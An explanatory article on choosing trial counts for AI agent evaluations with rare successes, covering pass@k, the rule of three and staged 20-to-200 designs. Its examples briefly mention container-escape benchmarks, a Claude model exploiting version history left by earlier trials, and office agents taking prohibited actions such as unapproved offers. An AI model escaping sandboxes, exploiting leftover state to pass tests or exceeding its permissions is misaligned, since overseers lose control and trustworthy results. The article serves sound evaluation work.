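# How many trials to run when an AI agent rarely succeeds: escalating from 20 to 200 runs, and what stopping at the first success costs

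## Success rates, trials and why a rare success matters

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps. Companies and government institutes test agents on tasks with a checkable result, such as finding a password hidden on a practice server. They usually run each task several times, because the same agent can fail on one run and succeed on the next with nothing changed.

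Suppose an evaluator runs such a task 20 times and the agent fails every time. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred has an 82% chance of failing all 20. So 20 failures do little to distinguish an agent that cannot do the task from one that rarely succeeds, and the second agent would probably succeed at least once in a few hundred trials. The evaluator has to decide whether to run more trials, how many, and when to stop. From here on, the example is a task with a true success rate of 1%.

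### Terms

A trial, or run, is one independent attempt at a task, in which the agent starts fresh and either succeeds or fails. The success rate, p, is the probability that a single trial succeeds, for a fixed agent, task and budget (the tokens, time or money the agent may use per attempt). Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from the observed rate, k/n, where k is the number of successes in n trials. For example, two successes in 200 trials give an observed rate of 1%.

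Language models pick their words partly at random, which is why p can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Some randomness remains even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software tasks. At temperature 0, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across ten identical repeats.

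The binomial distribution gives the probability of k successes in n trials as C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where p is the probability that each trial succeeds and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials succeed. With p = 1% and n = 200, the agent has a 13% chance of no success, 27% of exactly one, 27% of two, 18% of three and 14% of four or more. A correctly run evaluation can therefore measure a success rate of 0% or 2% when the true rate is 1%.

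Bias is an estimate's average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, minus the true value. If the evaluator fixes the number of trials beforehand, the observed rate has no bias. For an agent with a true success rate of 1%, most batches of 20 give 0%, some give 5%, a few give 10%, and the average is 1%. If the evaluator reports only the batches with at least one success, the reported rates average 5.5%, a bias of 4.5 points, even though every trial is genuine. Stopping a test at its first success also biases the observed rate upward.

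Variance measures how widely an estimate scatters around its average. For the observed success rate, it is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true success rate and n is the number of trials. If p is 1%, the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 2.2 percentage points with 20 trials and 0.7 with 200, which is still large relative to the rate.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact interval based on binomial probabilities, runs from 0 to 16.8% after 20 failures in 20 trials and from 0 to 1.8% after 200 failures in 200 trials.

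A stopping rule determines, from the results so far, whether to run another trial. "Always run 200" is also a stopping rule. In *VRL-Bench*, a comparison of agents on computer-control tasks, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) stopped at the first success or after six failed trials. The largest number of trials a rule allows is its cap, which is six in *VRL-Bench* and 200 in the running example.

### At least one success in k trials

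A single trial fails with probability 1 − p. If the trials don't influence one another, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where k now counts attempts and not successes. For p = 1% and k = 100 this is 1 − 0.99^100 = 1 − 0.366, or 63%. It is tempting to think that a hundred tries at 1% must produce a success, but more than a third of the time they produce none.

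| True success rate | pass@20 | pass@100 | pass@200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Since p is unknown, evaluators have to estimate pass@k from the trials they ran. The usual estimate, which Bjarnason and colleagues also use, is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain at least one success. For m trials with c successes, this is 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k). With one success in 200 trials, the estimated pass@100 is 50%, because a random half of the trials has a 50% chance of including that success.

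The formula with p in it holds for one task but is inaccurate when p is a benchmark average. DeepSWE-preview, an agent in the same study, solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt on average. With p set to 34.4%, the formula predicts 88% for five attempts, but the measured figure was 52.9%. The prediction is too high because success rates differ from task to task, and retries do little for the tasks an agent almost never solves.

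Users who need every attempt to work should look at pass^k, the probability that all k trials succeed. For a single task with success rate p, this is p^k. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which passes three trials in a row only about 42% of the time. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday office work, the best agent solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% in all three. An agent with a 1% success rate has a pass^k close to zero, so its rare successes can matter only when retries are possible.

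### When one success in a hundred matters

In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that runs cyber challenges for AI models, explains why a rare success matters for attackers. Many attackers need to break in only once. A failed attempt often leaves the target unchanged and the way in still open, attacks are hard to trace, and an attacker can try many targets at once. If a run costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, the expected cost per success is $100, which many attackers can easily afford.

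People looking for software flaws to fix are in much the same position. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan (2025) ran one prompt 100 times on about 12,000 lines of the Linux kernel's file-sharing code, using OpenAI's o3 model without agent tools. In one of the 100 runs, the model found the flaw that Heelan had planned to test it on. The output of other runs included a report of a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about. A year later, Anthropic ran its Claude Mythos Preview model a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

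A rare success can also be an early sign that later models will succeed often. The commentary *How scary is Claude Mythos?* reports that Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had identified in the Firefox browser into working attacks about 1% of the time, while its successor, Mythos, did so 72% of the time. This is one case, picked after the jump had happened, so it doesn't show how often a 1% success rate stays at 1% in later models.

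A rare success matters only if someone can recognise it among the failures. A working break-in is obvious, but if only one of a hundred bug reports is right, a competent reader still has to find it. The success must also be too hard to reach by guessing, since an agent that picks at random from four options is right a quarter of the time without any skill at the task.

A rare success matters much less if failed attempts can expose the attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, each failure is detected with probability d, and the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens. With no limit on attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is p / (p + (1 − p)d). If p is 1%, that chance is about 50% when d is 1%, 9% when d is 10%, and only 1% when every failure is detected. Whether a 1% success rate is alarming or harmless therefore depends on d, which most capability tests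 don't measure. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), acknowledges that its practice networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

Irregular accepts the point for skilled groups that target one live system, where a failure can alert the defenders or close the route for good. There, a high chance of success within a few attempts can matter more than cost. In ordinary office work, too, a failed run can do harm that a retry doesn't undo. The best agent in *CoworkerBench* solved some tasks on some runs but not on others. In half of those tasks, a failing run did something the task prohibited, such as making an offer nobody had approved.

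### "Can the agent ever do this?" and "how often does it?"

These two questions need different evidence, and much of the choice of design depends on which one the evaluator is asking.

One genuine success is enough to show that an agent can do a task, and further trials add nothing to that answer. No number of failures proves that it can't, though more failures lower the range of plausible success rates. Estimating how often the agent succeeds requires the full count of successes and failures. Even then, a single success leaves the rate very uncertain. After one success in 200 trials, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%, so the highest plausible rate is about two hundred times the lowest.

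Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports results for that autumn's models on a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score on a single run was 29%, but across all runs, the models together had solved 57% of the problems. Epoch AI then ran OpenAI's GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems that it had already failed 32 times. GPT-5 solved none of them. That rules out a large number of problems that needed only a hundred more tries, but Epoch AI does not call the ten impossible. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, its success rate is 1 in 1,024. At that rate, all 132 attempts would fail 88% of the time, and the model would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem.

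"Never" is even less informative with the small numbers of runs that most benchmarks use. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, and it never solved 83 of them. A task with a 10% success rate would fail all eight runs 43% of the time. Two modified versions of the agent, run alongside the original, solved seven of the 83, in 10 out of 664 runs. Nguyen does not credit the modifications, since such tasks would produce occasional successes anyway.

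### Independent trials with a constant rate

The binomial distribution and the formula for pass@k both require independent trials with the same success probability p. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, states that its repeated-attempt scores can be read as probabilities only if attempts are independent and identically distributed, given the task and a fixed configuration. This condition matters most when the evaluator sees only failures. For example, a test server might be misconfigured in half of all sessions, so that the agent succeeds in 2% of trials in a good session and none in a bad one. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance that all 200 trials in a single session fail is 51%, compared with 13% for independent trials with a 1% success rate.

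Shared infrastructure can affect success rates. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one model on the same coding tasks with six different allowances of computing resources. From the strictest allowance to the most generous, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. The engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, though they didn't measure this formally. Earlier trials can also affect later ones. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that its Claude model gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous trials.

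A model can change while its name stays the same. In AISI's first tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts but never completed a second simulation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, neither change is conclusive on its own, but pooling trials from both checkpoints could give a success rate that matches neither. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* attributes part of a public disagreement about the model to people discussing different versions of it.

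Letting an agent carry memory between trials deliberately breaks the assumption that every trial has the same success rate. Bai and colleagues compared plain retries with methods that let an agent take written notes from its failures into the next trial. On a simulated shopping site, one method raised the share of goals that GPT-5.4 nano reached within six trials from 39% to 55%. Another lowered the share for GLM-4.7-FlashX from 50% to 39%. Agents with memory are worth testing because real users may well run them that way. But their success rate on the sixth trial differs from their rate on the first, so 1 − (1 − p)^k no longer describes them.

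Evaluators can mostly satisfy the assumption by following an explicit protocol. In *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents, each attempt restarts both the environment and the agent's history, and no feedback passes from one attempt to the next. Evaluators may replace an attempt only if an infrastructure fault spoiled it, and the replaced attempt stays in the record. Mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets count as failures.

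## Choosing a fixed number of trials

In the simplest protocol, the evaluator sets the number of trials in advance and runs all of them regardless of the results. The number needed depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, the evaluator needs 299 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and 1,100 to estimate the success rate with a standard error equal to 30% of that rate.

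### Enough trials to see one success

The chance of at least one success in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as pass@k. To find how many trials give a chance c of at least one success, set the formula equal to c, solve for n and round up:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1% and c = 95%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so 299 trials.

| True success rate | Chance of a success in 20 trials | Chance in 200 trials | Trials for a 50% chance | Trials for 80% | Trials for 95% | Trials for 99% |
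|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% | 139 | 322 | 598 | 919 |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | 69 | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 5% | 64% | over 99.9% | 14 | 32 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | 7 | 16 | 29 | 44 |

When the success rate p is low, it takes about 3/p trials to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Two hundred trials give that chance only if the true rate is about 1.5% or higher.

The formula requires a value for p, which is unknown before the test. Evaluators can use the lowest rate that would matter in practice, which depends on how many attempts a real user or attacker could make. Suppose an attacker can make 100 attempts, and the evaluator wants to detect any success rate that gives the attacker at least an even chance of succeeding once or more. The lowest such rate is 0.69% per attempt, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at that rate takes 433 trials. For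 any number of attempts, the evaluator needs about 4.3 times as many trials, a ratio of ln(0.05)/ln(0.5). By this standard, 20 trials without a success are enough for an attacker with up to four attempts, and 200 are enough for one with up to 46.

A single success may also be spurious. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, 18 tasks in which an agent must break out of a container, a walled-off environment for running software. Its developers found four ways that models could escape without using the flaw the task was meant to test. At a 1% success rate, an evaluator who wants a 95% chance of at least two successes needs 473 trials, compared with 299 for at least one. Reading the transcript of one success usually takes less work than running another 174 trials.

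### Enough trials to measure the rate

The standard deviation of the observed rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), is also its standard error. For rare successes, its absolute size can mislead. With a success rate of 50%, an evaluator needs 2,500 trials to get the standard error down to one percentage point. With a success rate of 1%, 99 trials are enough, but an error of one point is then as large as the rate itself. It makes more sense to divide by p, which gives the relative standard error:

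√((1 − p)/(np))

Setting this equal to a target r gives n = (1 − p)/(p × r²).

| True success rate | Trials for a 50% relative error | Trials for 30% | Trials for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 796 | 2,212 | 19,900 |
| 1% | 396 | 1,100 | 9,900 |
| 5% | 76 | 212 | 1,900 |
| 10% | 36 | 100 | 900 |

When p is small, the relative error is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of successes. The evaluator therefore needs to expect four successes for a relative error of 50%, eleven for 30% and a hundred for 10%. With 400 trials at a true rate of 1%, the observed rate falls between 0.5% and 1.5% about 80% of the time. That is enough to tell a 1% agent from a 10% agent, but not reliably from a 2% agent. With the 200 trials of the running example, the expected number of successes is only two, and the relative error is 70%.

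### The rule of three

Suppose all n trials fail. An agent with success rate p produces that result with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p rises. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which the probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 20 failures, the rule gives 15% and the exact bound is 13.9%. After 200 failures, both are 1.5%. The rule always slightly overestimates the bound. A two-sided 95% interval has a slightly higher upper limit because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at that end.

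The usual reference for the rule is a medical paper, Hanley and Lippman-Hand's *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), but the idea is older. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, says the rule was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975 and that its origin is unknown.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that caused death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, only because some series were much larger than others. A high bound from a small series doesn't mean that the operation is more dangerous. Similarly, a high upper bound on the success rate for an unsolved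 task may only mean that the evaluator ran few trials.

It is a mistake to treat the upper bound as an estimate of the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a screening programme that had tested about 13,000 newborns without a false positive when one baby tested positive. They calculated a 1.8% chance that the baby had the disorder when they used the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, and a 5.3% chance when they used their best estimate of that rate. The seemingly cautious bound made the disorder look less likely than it was. Similarly, if an evaluator records the upper bound of 13.9% as the success rate of an old model that failed all 20 trials, a new model that succeeds 5% of the time will look worse than the old one.

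Winkler and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation, which combines the data with a prior, a distribution that describes which rates seemed plausible beforehand. In one of their examples, a new contrast agent for medical scans caused no serious reaction in 167 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that figure lowers the 95% limit to 0.11%. However, when no events have been observed, the result depends heavily on the prior. After 20 trials without an event, priors from a family that statisticians often treat as neutral give 95% limits from nearly zero to 13.3%. Evaluators rarely have a well-measured predecessor task to base a prior on, so for them a Bayesian calculation is a poor substitute for more trials.

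### How many trials current evaluations run

Most papers on agents run each task once, according to Bjarnason and colleagues. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities usually run more:

- Marchand and colleagues ran five trials for each model and task in SandboxEscapeBench.
- Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, where agents try to attack 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser. Each of its two variants, one with extra prompts about the remaining budget, had three trials. On a separate test with digital contracts that hold money, Anthropic used eight.
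- METR, a non-profit, estimates how long a task an agent can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* puts its count at around eight runs per task.
- Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, a version of 3CB for the UK institute's open-source testing software, runs ten repeats by default.
- *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of visual software engineering, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 three attempts per task.

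The table shows what such counts can detect on a single task.

| Trials | Chance of a success if p = 1% | If p = 5% | If p = 10% | 95% upper bound after no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 95% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% | 63% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% | 45% |
| 8 | 8% | 34% | 57% | 31% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% | 26% |

With ten trials or fewer, an evaluator has at most a 10% chance of seeing a success on a task that the agent solves 1% of the time. These counts suit tasks that an agent solves fairly often, but an evaluator can learn little from them about tasks it never solved. In SandboxEscapeBench, the models that Marchand and colleagues first tested never succeeded at the two hardest of five difficulty levels. Five failures on any one of those tasks are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

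Adding up trials across tasks gives a tighter bound on the average success rate, but not on the rate for any single task. On ExploitBench, each model had three trials in each of two variants on 41 flaws, or 246 in total. Claude Mythos Preview was the only model to gain full control of V8 without a proprietary set of tools. If the two variants count as one test, 246 failures put a model's average success rate below about 1.2%. With only six failures per flaw, its success rate on any one flaw could still be up to 39%.

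The number of trials can also change the headline score. Inspect Evals counts a 3CB task as solved if any repeat succeeds, so a task with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of counting as solved with ten repeats and a 41% chance with five. Scores of this kind are comparable only if the number of repeats is the same.

Practical limits explain some of the low counts. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) ran its own agents three times on each of 30 security challenges but ran Anthropic's Claude Code only once, because its usage limit allowed about three runs a day. At that pace, 200 trials on one challenge would take more than two months. Many SandboxEscapeBench runs cost only about $1. At that price, 200 trials on each of its 18 tasks would cost $3,600 per model, though the hardest tasks probably use more tokens and cost more.

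### More tasks or more trials per task

Every repeat of one task uses money that could pay for a trial on another. If the evaluator wants an average score, the best split depends on where the uncertainty comes from. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance due to the choice of questions from the variance due to the model's randomness. With N tasks and K trials on each, the variance of the average score is

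(V + S/K) / N

where V is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and S is the average of p(1 − p).

Running more trials per task reduces only the part of the variance that contains S. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), two trials per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds. These figures apply to a benchmark with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. On such a benchmark, 200 tasks with one trial each give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, while 20 tasks with ten trials each give 7.1 points for the same total of 200 trials.

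In its latest revision, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This made its estimates for recent models considerably more precise. However, writing a new eight-hour task costs far more than rerunning an old one, and the formula does not include the cost of writing tasks.

Spreading trials over more tasks loses almost all its advantage when successes are rare. Suppose half the tasks are impossible for the agent and the other half have a 2% success rate, for an average of 1%. Two hundred tasks with one trial each give a standard error of 0.70 percentage points, and 20 tasks with ten trials each give 0.73. Since the precision is about the same, the evaluator can choose the split based on what they want to learn about individual tasks.

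With a budget of 2,000 trials and tasks that all have a 1% success rate, an evaluator could run 20 trials on each of 100 tasks or 200 trials on each of ten. In the first case, the agent solves about 18 tasks at least once, and each of the other 82 could still have a success rate of up to 13.9%. In the second, it solves about nine, and the remaining one could still have a success rate of up to 1.5%. The first split is better for finding out how many kinds of task the agent can solve. If one task stands for a specific danger, the evaluator needs the 200 trials on that task. A staged design, which adds trials only where the first 20 all fail, is a compromise.

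Repeats can also show how far to trust a benchmark score. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) used recorded results from 880 coding problems, with five outputs for each. They sampled 1,100 outputs, taking one per problem and a second for 220 random problems. If the pairs mostly agree, the unsampled outputs probably agree too, which justifies a narrower interval. Compared with 1,100 outputs drawn at random, this method gave narrower intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%. It did badly on agents with up to two attempts per run, giving narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 comparisons. It also helps little in finding rare successes, because two trials of a task with a 1% success rate both fail 98% of the time.

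An evaluator comparing two agents on a benchmark can calculate how many times to run the whole set of tasks. If σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs and δ is the difference to detect, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² runs per agent. With the median σ of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Because their benchmark has 500 tasks, 36 runs is 18,000 trials per agent.

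Dropping tasks to make room for those runs is risky. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results to find how small a share of a benchmark's tasks would support the same comparisons as the full set. For AppWorld, 15% was enough, but SWE-bench Verified required 90%. On the related SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks left 27% of comparisons unresolved.

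Evaluators can also choose between many short trials and fewer long ones. AISI ran some older models on its simulated network attack an average of 15 times with a limit of 10 million tokens, but only five times with a limit of 100 million. Five attempts at the higher limit can use as many tokens as 50 at the lower one. If the short attempts succeed 1% of the time, 50 of them have a 39% chance of producing at least one success. Five long attempts match that only if their success rate is at least 9.6%. Longer attempts are therefore as good for finding a first success only if ten times the tokens raises the success rate almost tenfold.

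## Extending a test from 20 to 200 trials

Before a test, an evaluator usually can't tell whether the agent will solve a task often, rarely or never. A staged test starts with 20 trials and continues for up to 180 more only if all 20 fail. An agent with a 30% success rate has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing all 20, so its test almost always ends there. At a 1% success rate, most tests go past 20 trials.

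### The procedure

No published agent evaluation seems to include a rule for going from about 20 runs to about 200, so the steps below are a proposed design, not an established standard.

1. Write the plan before the first trial. It should fix the agent (model version, prompts and tools), the task version, the budget per trial, the size of each stage, the cap and the stopping rule. It should also define a success and list the faults that make a run invalid.
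2. Run 20 trials, and finish all of them even if an early one succeeds.
3. Read the transcript of every apparent success. If at least one is genuine, stop and report the count out of 20.
4. If none is genuine, read some of the failures before paying for more. The task may be broken, or the agent may not be trying. When GPT-5.2 failed a SandboxEscapeBench task, Marchand and colleagues found that 92% of the time it had stopped working before its budget ran out.
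5. Run the extension with the same set-up. Depending on the plan, this means either all 180 trials or as many as it takes to get one verified success.
6. Record every trial started, including invalid ones, with its number, result, cost and reason for ending. If nothing succeeded, report the total spent, because, as Irregular points out, a task unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

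### Four designs and what they cost

In the fixed design, the evaluator always runs 200 trials. In the full extension, the evaluator runs 20 trials and, if none succeeds, runs another 180. In the stopped extension, the evaluator also runs 20 trials first but, if none succeeds, continues only until the first success or a total of 200 trials. In the first-success design, the evaluator stops at the first success, even if it comes within the first 20 trials, or after 200 trials if none succeeds.

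The expected number of trials for the full extension is simple to work out. The first 20 always take place, and the other 180 take place with probability (1 − p)^20:

20 + 180 × (1 − p)^20

For p = 1%, this is 20 + 180 × 0.818, or 167 trials.

In the first-success design, trial number j takes place only if all j − 1 trials before it failed, which has probability (1 − p)^(j − 1). The expected number of trials is the sum of these probabilities from j = 1 to 200:

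(1 − (1 − p)^200) / p

For p = 1%, this is 0.866 / 0.01, or 87. Without a cap, it would be 1/p, or 100.

The stopped extension combines the two formulas. The first 20 trials always take place, and with probability (1 − p)^20 a first-success test with a cap of 180 follows:

20 + (1 − p)^20 × (1 − (1 − p)^180) / p

For p = 1%, this is 20 + 0.818 × 83.6, or 88.

| True success rate | Fixed design | Full extension | Stopped extension | First-success design |
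|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 196 | 182 | 181 |
| 1% | 200 | 167 | 88 | 87 |
| 5% | 200 | 85 | 27 | 20 |
| 30% | 200 | 20 | 20 | 3 |

All four designs find a success whenever any of the first 200 trials would have succeeded, so they have the same chance of finding at least one. When p is 1%, that chance is 87%, and the first-success design takes 113 fewer trials on average than the fixed design. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the agent can ever do the task should therefore use the first-success design.

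The fixed design is best for measuring how often the agent succeeds, because its observed rate is unbiased. The full extension can be used to measure both how often the agent succeeds and whether it can do the task at all, but it does so less well. It gives 200 trials to most tasks with a 1% success rate, but it stops at 20 if the agent succeeds in those first trials, so its observed rate is biased upward. The stopped extension is mainly useful for finding out whether the agent can do the task. It also gives a rough rate for tasks the agent solves often, since it always completes the first 20 trials. At a 1% success rate, completing them adds fewer than two trials, on average, to a test that stops at the first success.

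Stopping at the first success can save many trials. Bai and colleagues compared five ways of retrying on 2,220 cases, stopping each method on a case at its first success or after six trials. All five methods shared the first trial of each case, so they would have needed 57,720 trials without stopping early, but needed only 16,946.

Published results don't always make clear whether the evaluator wanted to know if a model can solve a task or how often it does. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved all 22 medium and hard single-objective challenges at least once. This shows that the model can solve each challenge, but it counts a challenge solved in every run the same as one solved in 1% of runs.

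Across a whole benchmark, the hardest tasks take up most of the trials in staged testing. Suppose an agent solves 30 tasks 30% of the time, ten tasks 1% of the time and another ten never. The fixed design takes 10,000 trials, the full extension about 4,280, the stopped extension about 3,480 and the first-success design about 2,970. Each total includes 2,000 trials on the ten tasks the agent never solves. Stopping rules of this kind can't reduce that number, because they end a test early only after a success.

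On one of Irregular's own challenges, which involved a misused cryptographic scheme, a frontier model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run. If 1.7% is the true rate, running all 200 trials would cost $762, while stopping the extension at the first success would cost about $228 on average. On another challenge, which involved moving through a network, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each. If that is the true rate, the costs would be $8,036 and about $1,220. An evaluator should still budget for all 200 trials, since the true rate may be zero.

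A first stage of 20 trials is a compromise, because the best length depends on the success rate. For the full extension with a cap of 200, the first stage that minimises the expected number of trials is about 12 if the success rate is 30%, 43 if it is 5% and 78 if it is 1%. A longer first stage finds more of the rare successes before the extension, but it wastes trials on tasks the agent solves easily. At 1%, the expected number of trials is 167 with a first stage of 20 and still 134 with a first stage of 78.

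### Published staged schedules

Epoch AI extended a test from 32 runs to 132, close to this scale, but only for ten selected mathematics problems rather than every problem that had no successful runs.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a more detailed schedule in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restarted a coding agent from checkpoints along its failed runs and measured how often it then succeeded. They began with eight restarts at each checkpoint, added more checkpoints where the success rate fell sharply, and then raised both ends of the largest fall to 32 restarts in total. In a separate stage, they used up to 24 restarts to look for the point after which the run was lost, and required a 95% upper bound on the success rate below 15%. That threshold would be too loose for rare successes, since an agent with a 1% chance of recovering would fail all 24 restarts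 79% of the time.

Their results also show that a striking early result can shrink when evaluators pick it out and test it further. In 34 of the 47 failed runs they studied, the fall they had picked shrank after more restarts, because some of its original size had been luck, and a smaller fall that they had not retested became the largest. Extending a test after 20 failures has the same problem in reverse, because on some of the extended tasks the agent was merely unlucky in the first 20 trials.

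Shen and colleagues ran 150 tasks eight times each and kept the 21 with two to six successes. They ran no further trials on the 28 tasks with no successes, which is the opposite of the 20-to-200 rule. This made sense because they wanted to find where a run that could have succeeded went wrong.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) also reports stopping after a count of zero. The researchers planned to include another company's agent in an experiment on a type of failure they call collapse. The agent never collapsed in a pilot of 120 episodes, so they dropped it under a preregistered rule. That result is compatible with a collapse rate of up to 2.5%. Dropping the agent cut the experiment in half but left open whether the findings hold for models from other companies.

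When tasks get different numbers of runs, "never solved" means different things for different tasks. Across all of Nguyen's experiments with a small coding agent on one workstation, 263 tasks received between 6 and 31 runs each, and 59% were never solved. The original agent failed 34 of 48 screening tasks in all six of its runs. After 24 runs, some with modified versions of the agent, 28 of the 48 were still unsolved.

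Other staged methods, such as the rules described in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), continue until the interval around a score is narrower than a chosen width. Such rules can stop too early when success is rare. If the target is a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval no more than five percentage points wide, the test ends after 72 failures in a row, but an agent with a 1% success rate has a 48.5% chance of failing all 72. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, sequential testing's main advantage is that it directs effort to where it can still change the result. After 72 failures, more trials could still change the result by producing a first success.

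### Simon's two-stage design

Two-stage tests have a longer history in medicine. In 1989, the statistician Richard Simon published designs for early trials in which every patient gets the same treatment and either responds or doesn't. Researchers treat a first group and stop if too few respond. Otherwise they treat a second group and use the combined count to decide whether to test the treatment in a larger trial.

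*StatClaim* (2026) gives the first design in Simon's tables as an example, in which a response rate of 5% is too low to be of interest and a rate of 25% is worth pursuing. Researchers treat nine patients and stop if none responds. If at least one does, they treat another 15, and the treatment passes if more than two of the 24 respond. The chance of dropping the treatment after nine patients is 63% if its response rate is 5%, and 8% if the rate is 25%. At a 5% response rate, the trial needs an average of 14.5 patients.

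*Two-stage single-arm trials are rarely reported adequately* (2020) summarises Simon's two methods for choosing the group sizes. One minimises the expected number of patients when the treatment's success rate is no better than the uninteresting rate, and the other minimises the largest number the trial could need. The 20 and 200 in the running example are round figures that come from neither method, and an evaluator with a clear idea of which success rates matter could choose better ones.

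In Simon's example, researchers stop if no patient responds, because a treatment that rarely works is not worth giving to more patients. Under the 20-to-200 rule, the evaluator instead continues if none of the first 20 trials succeeds, because a success rate of 1% may still matter.

The difference arises because Simon's design helps researchers decide whether to move a treatment towards the large trials that decide its approval. The rates involved are also usually much higher than 1%. In one example from *Calibration of clinical trial sample size based on design utility* (2026), 45 patients are enough to compare a response rate of 30% with a target of 50%. Stopping early also protects patients from a treatment that doesn't work, whereas failed agent trials on a practice server mostly cost money.

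Simon's design is still a useful model for a plan because two sample sizes and two cutoffs define the whole procedure. From these, anyone can calculate how often the test will stop early and how often it will reach the wrong decision. Evaluators should do these calculations themselves, since even standard tables contain errors. *StatClaim* rechecked 102 of Simon's designs and found that four of the printed early-stopping probabilities were off by more than half a percentage point.

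### Deciding which runs count

Infrastructure faults such as server outages will spoil some of the 200 long runs, and the evaluator should replace those. But the evaluator might also replace runs in which the agent itself failed, which would inflate the observed success rate.

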